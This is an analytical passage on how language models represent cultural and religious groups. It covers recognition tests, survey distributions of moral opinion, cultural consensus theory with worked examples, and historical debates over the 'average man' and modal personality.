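A model may answer poorly on behalf of a group because it learned a distorted picture of the group, or because the task is hard. It has to choose among a huge number of possible replies, and the result also depends on the prompt's wording and the sampling settings. Pandey, Saha and Choudhury (2026) try to separate these causes in *To Generate or Discriminate?* by reversing the task. They show a model how someone behaved and ask which country the person comes from.

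One dataset records what readers from India, Mexico and the United States found hard to understand in English book reviews. Four models, including GPT-4o, identified the readers' country more accurately from these real difficulties than from difficulties that models had simulated. The models could evidently use patterns in the real behaviour that the simulations failed to reproduce, although the poor simulations had suggested that the models had little information about these readers. When the models judged individual readers, they did worse, and real difficulties gave almost no advantage over simulated ones.

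Some of that fall is unavoidable. For example, if a country's people divide 55/30/15 over answers A, B and C, the rest of the world divides 60/37/3, and a speaker is equally likely to come from either, then someone who answers C has a 15/(15 + 3), or 83 percent, chance of coming from that country. But A and B are both slightly more common elsewhere, so the best guess for anyone who gives either answer is "elsewhere". A guesser who knows all the percentages but sees only one answer is right just 56 percent of the time. Guessing would be much easier with many answers from the same group.

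The recognition test can therefore show that a model contains useful information that is missing from its simulations. It is weaker at detecting exaggeration, because a model with a caricatured view of a country can still get a high score. Suppose a model's estimates of the country's shares are 34/16/50, the stereotyped figures from Bordalo and colleagues' formula. It would still answer "the country" for C and "elsewhere" for A and B, and so get the same score of 56 percent. The difference would appear only if the model also gave its confidence, which would be 94 percent for C instead of 83.

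### The right spread around the wrong centre

Asking a model for the distribution of answers can fail in the same way. The stereotyped shares of 34/16/50 are about as varied as the real shares of 55/30/15, so a researcher who checked only the spread would find almost nothing wrong.

Asking a model for a group's average answer, instead of having it role-play one member, does not by itself make the average accurate. When Eriksson and colleagues asked models to estimate each society's average rating of everyday behaviours, the estimates correlated only weakly with the real differences between societies.

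Repeating the request also can't show whether the percentages are accurate, only whether the model is consistent. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open models for probability distributions over choices such as travel destinations. Each model's most likely choices soon stabilized when the researchers repeated the prompt, but the distributions differed between models. Llama models of different sizes gave distributions that were 0.36 to 0.50 apart on a scale where 1 means no overlap, while changes to the prompt moved a model's distribution by only 0.13 to 0.33. The study covered preferences about travel and shopping, so models may differ less on national opinion.

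### A reply that names several positions

An ordinary user may have no use for a table of percentages, but a model can put the same information into a sentence or two. In Durmus and colleagues' example, about 42 percent of Russians called sex between unmarried adults acceptable, 31 percent called it unacceptable, and the remaining 27 percent did neither. A model asked how someone from Russia would answer could reply:

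"Around four in ten Russians find this morally acceptable and three in ten find it unacceptable. The rest take neither view, and some of them say it isn't a moral issue."

This reply, read as 40/30/30, puts about 3 percent of Russians in the wrong group. The single answer "acceptable" would misplace 58 percent of them, and "unacceptable" 69 percent. Even if the model swapped the first two groups, and wrote that four in ten found it unacceptable and three in ten acceptable, it would misplace only 12 percent. But it would then be wrong about which view is more common, and a reader who remembered only the first half of the sentence would come away with the stereotype.

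Rough shares are a better match for models' knowledge than exact percentages. GPT-4o's descriptions of American opinion misplaced more than a fifth of the population on average, so "42 percent" would imply more precision than the model has. Özkan's results are also a reason for caution about small minorities. If the distributions that models state tend to be too spread out, a model may overstate how common the views at the ends of the scale are, so naming the two or three largest positions is probably safer than listing them all.

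A reply that gives the range of answers would also help when many users rely on one model. Even if mode collapse means they all get the same reply word for word, it does little harm, because that reply already includes the different answers.

### When the user needs one voice

A novelist who wants a Japanese character to speak, or a researcher who needs a separate answer from each simulated respondent, needs one person's answer rather than a sentence about four in ten people. They can still start by asking the model for the distribution of answers. If the model gives 55% for A, 30% for B and 15% for C, ordinary software can pick one at random in those proportions. A second prompt then asks the model to speak as a Japanese person who holds the chosen view. This way the model doesn't have to make the random choice, which assistants do badly, but its reply could still be a caricature of someone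 who holds that view.

If the stated shares are right, this method gives the right mix of answers to one question, but it does not give believable people across several questions, because separate draws ignore which opinions go together. Özkan proposes assigning each answer to a profile that it suits, while keeping the overall shares fixed. That requires the model to match views to the kinds of people who hold them, and Doudkin's results suggest that it may do this poorly. Doudkin drew sets of answers from the simulated people's probabilities, then shuffled the probabilities among the people and drew again. The shuffled sets matched the real combinations of answers about as well as the unshuffled sets on one survey and slightly better on another.

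The share of a country's people who give each answer is least useful to someone who wants to express their own opinion, like the users Tao and colleagues had in mind. Neither the most common Japanese answer nor a random one is likely to match a particular Japanese user's view on every question. But the model can ask that user, unlike a simulated respondent, what they think. It could name the two or three main positions and ask which is closest to theirs, and it would learn more about their view from a one-word reply than from their nationality.

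## Whether "what would a member of this culture say?" has one right answer

"What would a Catholic say?" can mean at least five things. The user may want to know what a randomly chosen Catholic would say, what most Catholics say, what Catholics agree the community expects, what the Church's authorities teach, or what outsiders find distinctive about Catholics. If these questions have different answers, no single reply can be right for all of them. Some replies that look like errors may then correctly answer a question the researcher did not mean to ask.

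### One moral question with several answers

For example, *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (Evans and Corichi, 2026) reports what 3,605 American adults told the Pew Research Center about whether using contraceptives is morally wrong. The table combines its figures for Catholics with the Church's position.

| What the user wants to know | Answer for American Catholics |
|---|---|
| What would a randomly chosen member say? | "Not a moral issue" (45%), "acceptable" (41%) or "wrong" (13%) |
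| What do most members say? | "Not a moral issue" is the most common answer, but no option has a majority |
| What do members agree the community expects? | Unknown, because the survey asked only for people's own views |
| What do the authorities teach? | Wrong |
| What do outsiders find distinctive? | Probably "wrong", which 13% of Catholics and 6% of Protestants chose |

The last row is a prediction from the ratio account of stereotypes, since the survey had no question about what people think of Catholics. "Wrong" is the only answer much more common among Catholics than among Protestants, and it is also what the Church teaches. A model that answers "wrong" when told to speak as a Catholic may therefore be reporting doctrine correctly or caricaturing believers, and we cannot tell which from the answer alone.

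On abortion, the readings are harder to tell apart. The Church teaches that abortion is wrong, and 55 percent of American Catholics agree, so the official answer is also the most common one. But it doesn't distinguish Catholics from Protestants, 60 percent of whom call abortion wrong.

Many Catholics' opinions differ from doctrine again when the question is whether abortion should be legal rather than whether it is wrong. New Hampshire Public Radio's *6 in 10 U.S. Catholics are in favor of abortion rights* (2024) reports that about 60 percent of Catholics want abortion to be legal in all or most cases, contrary to the Church's position. If both surveys describe the same population, at least 15 percent of American Catholics think abortion is wrong but want it to be legal in all or most cases (60 + 55 − 100). A model that derived every answer from doctrine would never give that combination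 of answers.

An answer can be bad even when the question is ambiguous. In the Russian example from Durmus and colleagues, "unacceptable" was neither the most common answer among Russians nor one that set them apart from Americans. Russia also has no authority that decides sexual morality for all its citizens. The answer could still have been right about what Russians think others expect of them, but the survey did not measure that.

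### Doctrine and believers

"What does Catholic teaching say?" can have a definite answer because the Church has people with the authority to give one, and no poll of believers can overrule them. In Catholic World Report's *Gallup poll* (2026), the Catholic ethicist Joseph Meaney objects to measuring ethics by polling because "what is right is not necessarily popular". But someone who wants to know what Catholics think needs a poll, because the official teaching would badly mislead them. According to The Tablet's *Moral attitudes vary starkly between Christians across the world, survey reveals* (2026), in every European country surveyed, fewer than 14 percent of Christians considered contraception morally unacceptable.

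Believers' opinions also depend heavily on where they live. Evans, Lesage and colleagues (2026), in *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad*, compared moral views in 25 countries. In Spain, 40 percent of Christians called abortion morally unacceptable, compared with 7 percent in Sweden. Among Muslims, the share was 93 percent in Indonesia and about a third in Israel. But Catholics and Protestants in the same country tended to hold similar views. In Canada, 15 percent of Catholics and 16 percent of Protestants considered divorce unacceptable. For some questions, a believer's country is a better guide to their opinion than their denomination.

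Even an official answer can change over time. In 2018, the Catholic Church revised its catechism to call the death penalty inadmissible, where the earlier text had allowed it in rare cases. Many religions also have no equivalent of the pope. Sunni Muslims follow several schools of law and Protestants belong to thousands of denominations, so a question about what their religion teaches may have several answers, depending on which authority one accepts. Official answers are even scarcer for nationalities. Japan, for example, has laws but no official doctrine on whether most people can be trusted.

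The label also leaves open who counts as a member. Pew counts people who describe themselves as Catholic, while the Church counts people who have been baptised. Evans and colleagues found that people who consider religion very important are generally more likely to condemn the behaviours in the survey, so a stricter definition of membership would usually produce more condemnation. If only people who accept every Church teaching count as "real" Catholics, Catholics will agree with the Church completely, because the definition excludes everyone who disagrees.

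Yao and colleagues had to decide who counted as a member of a nationality before they could recruit anyone. They checked a combination of signs, including citizenship, ethnicity, length of residence, main language, family background and how people described themselves. A model given only the word "Japanese" has no such definition to follow.

### How agreement can reveal a shared answer

Anthropologists face a similar problem when they ask people about local customs and get conflicting replies. Some informants may know the custom better than others, or there may be no single custom to know. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) developed cultural consensus theory, a mathematical way to tell these cases apart. The University of Manchester's *What is Cultural Consensus Analysis?* compares it to recovering a test's lost answer key from the answers of the people who know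 the most.

The theory makes three assumptions. Every question has one culturally correct answer, which is the same for all informants. Informants answer independently, so they agree only because they know the same key or happen to guess alike. And each informant has the same chance of knowing the answer to every question. This chance is the informant's competence, *D*. An informant who doesn't know the answer picks one of the *L* options at random, so the chance of a correct answer is

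*D* + (1 − *D*)/*L*.

The anthropologist cannot observe this directly, because nobody has the key. But the anthropologist can see how often two informants give the same answer. If their competences are *D*₁ and *D*₂, the probability of a match is

*M* = *D*₁*D*₂ + (1 − *D*₁*D*₂)/*L*,

which rearranges to *D*₁*D*₂ = (*LM* − 1)/(*L* − 1). Each pair of informants therefore reveals the product of their two competences, and three informants give three equations in three unknowns.

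Suppose Ana, Luis and Rosa answer a long list of true-or-false questions. Ana and Luis agree on 86 percent of them, Ana and Rosa on 72.5 percent, and Luis and Rosa on 70 percent. The formula gives 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40 as the products of each pair's competences. Multiplying the two products that involve Ana and dividing by the third gives the square of her competence, 0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40 = 0.81, so her competence is 0.9. Dividing her two products by 0.9 gives 0.8 for Luis and 0.5 for Rosa. With more informants there are more equations than unknowns, and software finds the competences that fit best.

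The next step is to estimate the answer key, giving more weight to more competent informants. Suppose one informant has a competence of 0.8 and another 0.2, so on a true-or-false question the first is right 90 percent of the time and the second 60 percent. If the first says "true" and the second says "false", a simple vote is tied. But the probability of getting these two responses is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 if the correct answer is "true" and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 if it is "false". If "true" and "false" were equally likely to be correct at the start, "true" now has a probability of 0.36/0.42, or about 86 percent.

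Romney and colleagues tested the method on general knowledge, where they had the answer key. They gave 40 true-or-false questions to 41 students at the University of California, Irvine. The competences estimated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with the students' actual scores, and the recovered key was right on 39 questions. The exception was a false statement that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton, which most of the students believed. Agreement can therefore show what a group believes even when the belief is false.

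### Testing whether there is one key

The theory includes a test of whether a set of answers supports a single key. If the theory's assumptions hold, giving each informant one competence score and multiplying the scores in pairs should reproduce the whole table of agreement between informants. Factor analysis checks this by splitting the table into patterns, or factors, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much of the table it accounts for. The first eigenvalue should be several times as large as the second, and every informant should have a positive weight on the first factor. A negative weight would mean that the informant systematically disagrees with the others.

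Romney and colleagues applied the test to interviews in a Guatemalan town, where informants had said whether each of 27 diseases was contagious and whether it needed a "hot" or "cold" remedy.

| Questions | First eigenvalue divided by the second | Average correlation between informants |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Irvine | 5.1 | 0.30 |
| Contagious diseases, Guatemala | 8.6 | 0.69 |
| Hot and cold remedies, Guatemala | 1.2 | 0.13 |

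The informants clearly shared a set of beliefs about contagion, but not about remedies, where 11 of the 23 had negative weights. Romney and colleagues checked whether the other 12 might form a separate culture with its own answer key, but they failed the test too. The townspeople had no agreed list of which diseases needed hot remedies and which needed cold ones, even though a visitor might well have described these remedies as the town's most characteristic belief.

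This test gives a reasonable condition for letting one person represent a group. The informants' average competence on contagion was 0.82, so a typical informant would give the shared answer to a yes-or-no question about 91 percent of the time. A language model that answered as one townsperson, always giving the shared answer, would misrepresent hardly anyone on contagion, but no single person could represent the town on remedies.

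When an answer key does exist, the researcher needs few people to find it. If the informants' average competence is 0.7, nine of them are enough to classify 95 percent of true-or-false questions with 99 percent confidence. If the average is 0.5, the researcher needs 23.

The theory covers shared beliefs, and Romney and colleagues say that preferences need a different kind of model. This restriction matters for opinion surveys. Suppose people's views on many unrelated questions each split 55/30/15 over three options, with a different option in the lead each time. Two people then give the same answer 41.5 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent by guessing, and the formula gives everyone a competence of 0.35. With enough questions, the table of agreement would also have a single dominant factor. The method would therefore treat people who hold different opinions as if they knew about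 a third of a shared answer key and guessed the rest.

A second check is the average correlation between informants. Romney and colleagues advise that the assumptions probably fail if it is much below 0.3. In this example the comparable figure is about 0.12, so a careful researcher would reject the supposed consensus.

The same group may also share an answer key for one question but not for another. American Catholics would probably agree closely on what the Church teaches about contraception, but they disagree with each other about whether it is wrong, and most disagree with the Church.

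### Consensus among people and among models

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) used the theory in *Carefully Considering Culture* to compare language models with respondents to the World Values Survey. They chose ten countries and 146 questions in 12 domains, such as religious values and perceptions of corruption. Five countries had little ethnic diversity (Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands) and five had more (Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States). Ten models answered each question under six differently worded prompts, which gave 60 simulated respondents per country.

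For each country and domain, Pothugunta and Lalor calculated the people's consensus answer to each question and the models' consensus answer, then measured how often the two matched after rounding. They also compared how much of the variance the first factor explained in each group. A larger share for the models means that the models agreed with each other more than the people did.

| Domain | Same consensus answer, less diverse countries | Same consensus answer, more diverse countries | Models' extra agreement, less diverse (points) | Models' extra agreement, more diverse (points) |
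|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 80% | 100% | 17.6 | 16.7 |
| Corruption | 88% | 80% | 12.1 | 22.8 |
| Science and technology | 48% | 36% | 15.0 | 20.2 |
| Economic values | 32% | 28% | 8.2 | 13.9 |
| Ethical values and norms | 50% | 34% | −21.6 | −10.1 |
| Happiness and well-being | 36% | 44% | −30.5 | −3.1 |

Across all 12 domains, the models' consensus matched the human one on roughly half the questions. The models agreed with each other more than people did in 18 of the 24 combinations of domain and country group. Pothugunta and Lalor distinguish three patterns. On religion and corruption, the models matched the human consensus but exaggerated its strength. On science and economics, the answers they agreed on often differed from the human consensus. On well-being in the less diverse countries, people agreed with each other, but the models did not reproduce that agreement.

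The last pattern may have little to do with culture. The well-being questions include how often the respondent's family has gone without enough food or medicine in the past year. In countries such as Japan and the Netherlands, most people presumably say "never" because they can afford both. Their agreement would then reflect similar circumstances rather than a custom that a model could learn. Well-being was also the only domain in which the extra agreement differed significantly between the two groups of countries, so the difference could reflect prosperity as much as ethnic diversity.

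Agreement among the models is also hard to interpret. Under the theory, agreement is evidence of knowledge only if informants answer independently. Five of the ten models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, and all ten probably learned from much of the same text, so their agreement may reflect shared mistakes as well as shared knowledge. The human "consensus" is a weighted average of the answers, so it may not match anyone's view. If half of a country chose 1 on a ten-point scale and half chose 10, the average would be 5.5.

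The eigenvalue test could reveal such cases. Pothugunta and Lalor acknowledge that a low ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second indicates a lack of consensus, but they do not report the ratio for each country and domain, so their results do not show which of these questions have a shared answer that one speaker could legitimately give.

Some models had higher competence scores than the human respondents, for instance on economic values. Pothugunta and Lalor point out that this only means the models' answers were closer to the majority pattern. A model that always gave the most common answer would get a very high competence score, although hardly any real member of the culture answers that way.

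### The average man and the modal Tuscarora

The dispute over whether one person can represent a group is much older than language models. In 1835 the Belgian astronomer and statistician Adolphe Quetelet proposed the "average man", an imaginary person with a population's average height, weight and even tendency to commit crimes. Quetelet treated this person as the type of a nation and individual differences as deviations from it, as an astronomer treats scattered measurements of one star.

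The mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot objected that an average man could be impossible, because the averages might be incompatible with one another. If one right-angled triangle has sides of 3, 4 and 5 and another has sides of 5, 12 and 13, the average sides are 4, 8 and 9. These do not form a right-angled triangle, since 4² + 8² is 80 and 9² is 81.

In the 1940s, anthropologists studying "national character" repeated Quetelet's approach. Several gave members of a community the Rorschach test, in which people describe what they see in inkblots. They then averaged the scores and interpreted the averages as if they were one person's results. Anthony Wallace planned to do the same with 70 adults of the Tuscarora, a Native American people, until a psychologist called the procedure psychologically meaningless.

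Wallace (1952), in *Modal Personality of Tuscarora Indians*, looked instead for real people who were typical. For each of 21 scores, he found the most common value and accepted anything within about one standard deviation of it. These ranges were wide. On one score, the most common value was 1, and the accepted range of 0 to 4 included 51 of the 70 adults. A person belonged to the modal type only if all 21 scores fell within the accepted ranges.

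Twenty-six adults, or 37 percent, met this condition, so only a minority had the personality Wallace defined as most typical of the Tuscarora. He considered another 16 (23 percent) close enough to be loosely represented by the type. The remaining 28 (40 percent) were not represented at all.

The share depends on the method. If 95 percent of people passed each of 21 unrelated tests, only 34 percent would pass them all, and adding tests would lower that further. The Rorschach is also unreliable, and published estimates of its reliability varied so much that Wallace assumed a value of 0.8. But the study shows how to use a representative person honestly, which is to count how many people the description fits and not apply it to the rest.

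Wallace also rejected the idea that a culture gives everyone the same personality. Each child has a different series of experiences, even where people broadly agree on how to raise children. A description of the culture can therefore predict which experiences will be common but is a poor guide to any one person.

Inferring facts about individuals from facts about groups is called the ecological fallacy. In 1950 the sociologist William Robinson gave an example from the American census. States with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, yet immigrants were less likely to be literate than people born in the country. Immigrants tended to settle in states where other people could read. Someone with only the state figures might have concluded that immigrants were especially literate.

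A model or its user can make a similar mistake by treating a national average as a fact about every citizen. Even if the model reports the average Japanese answer perfectly, the user still doesn't know what their Japanese colleague thinks.

### Objections to speaking as a group

Some critics would object to "answer as a Japanese person" even if the model's answers were accurate. Their first concern is essentialism, the belief that a group has fixed characteristics that make its members what they are. Wang and colleagues argue that putting an identity label in a prompt means assuming that the identity makes a relevant difference, and that doing so repeatedly could make differences between groups seem inherent and insurmountable. They suggest prompting with something else, such as political orientation or patterns of behaviour, when the user only wants a variety of answers.

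This objection is stronger against some requests than others. Pew also divides its results by religion, but readers of a table showing that 13 percent of American Catholics condemn contraception can see that Catholics disagree. The risk of stereotyping is greater when a model speaks as one Catholic and gives Catholicism as the reason for every opinion. The model in the Russian example cited Orthodox morality, which made a disputed opinion sound like a consequence of being Russian.

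The second concern is who has the right to speak. In *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), the philosopher Linda Alcoff argued that a speaker's social position affects how their words are understood and trusted. When privileged people speak for less privileged ones, they can reinforce the inequality that keeps those people from being heard, even if they mean well.

Wang and colleagues apply this argument to language models, using examples from disability politics. Relatives and carers who speak for autistic people have often called for medical treatment, while autistic people may prefer accommodation and less stigma. Researchers have also blindfolded sighted people to simulate blindness instead of asking blind people to take part. A simulated respondent could have the same effect if it replaces people whom researchers already tend to leave out.

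More accurate answers would not fully meet this objection. Even if a model correctly tells a company what blind customers need, blind people have had no chance to raise a problem that the company did not think to ask about. They also cannot correct the model or hold it to account, as they could with an elected representative.

However, neither argument leads to a complete ban. Alcoff rejected the view that people should only ever speak for themselves, partly because some people would then have no one to speak up for them. She recommended considering the likely effects in each case. Wang and colleagues accept that simulation may be justified in a pilot for a study that will later involve real people, when a study would otherwise cost too much, or when the questions would expose participants to distressing material.

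Alcoff also thought that speaking about others raises many of the same problems as speaking for them, so asking for percentages does not fully avoid the objection. But a percentage is easier to challenge than an answer from an invented person, because members of the group can compare it with what they told the pollsters.

### Ambiguous questions can still have answers

The request can have several meanings and still make sense. If someone asks how tall a Dutch man is, most people would understand the question and give an average, although Dutch men vary in height. Once the user has chosen a meaning, a researcher can check the answers to many of these questions, for example by using a survey to find what share of Catholics accept contraception or a catechism to find what the Church teaches. Where people disagree about the norm itself, the consensus test can show that there is no single answer,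 which is also a correct result.

People usually infer what the question means from context. A student preparing for a theology exam who asks what a Catholic would say about contraception probably wants the official teaching. A pharmacist who asks the same thing while planning what to stock needs to know what customers think. When earlier parts of the conversation contain similar clues, the model doesn't have to rely on the label alone.

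If the context does not show which meaning the user intends, the model can ask. For a quick question, asking may be more trouble than it is worth, and a reply can often cover two readings: "The Catholic Church teaches that contraception is wrong, but only about one in eight American Catholics agree." This prevents the user from mistaking the doctrine for the believers' opinion.

Many experiments give the model no such opportunity. The prompts in Pothugunta and Lalor's study required a single number. One asked how "someone from" the country would answer, which suggests an individual, while another asked for a "culturally appropriate answer", which suggests a norm. The researchers compared the answers to both with surveys of what people said about themselves. They found that the wording mattered less than the domain and the country group, so mixing the two kinds of question probably did not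 cause their main results. But *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* concluded from its comparison of wordings that adapting to a user from a country, playing a person from there and predicting such a person's answer are not interchangeable tasks.

Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by deciding what the question means before they write the prompt. Yao and colleagues do this by defining their goal as matching the distribution of judgments within a community, in situations that its members consider culturally important. Under that definition, a model that always gives the most common answer is wrong, even if that answer would satisfy a user who wanted the majority view.
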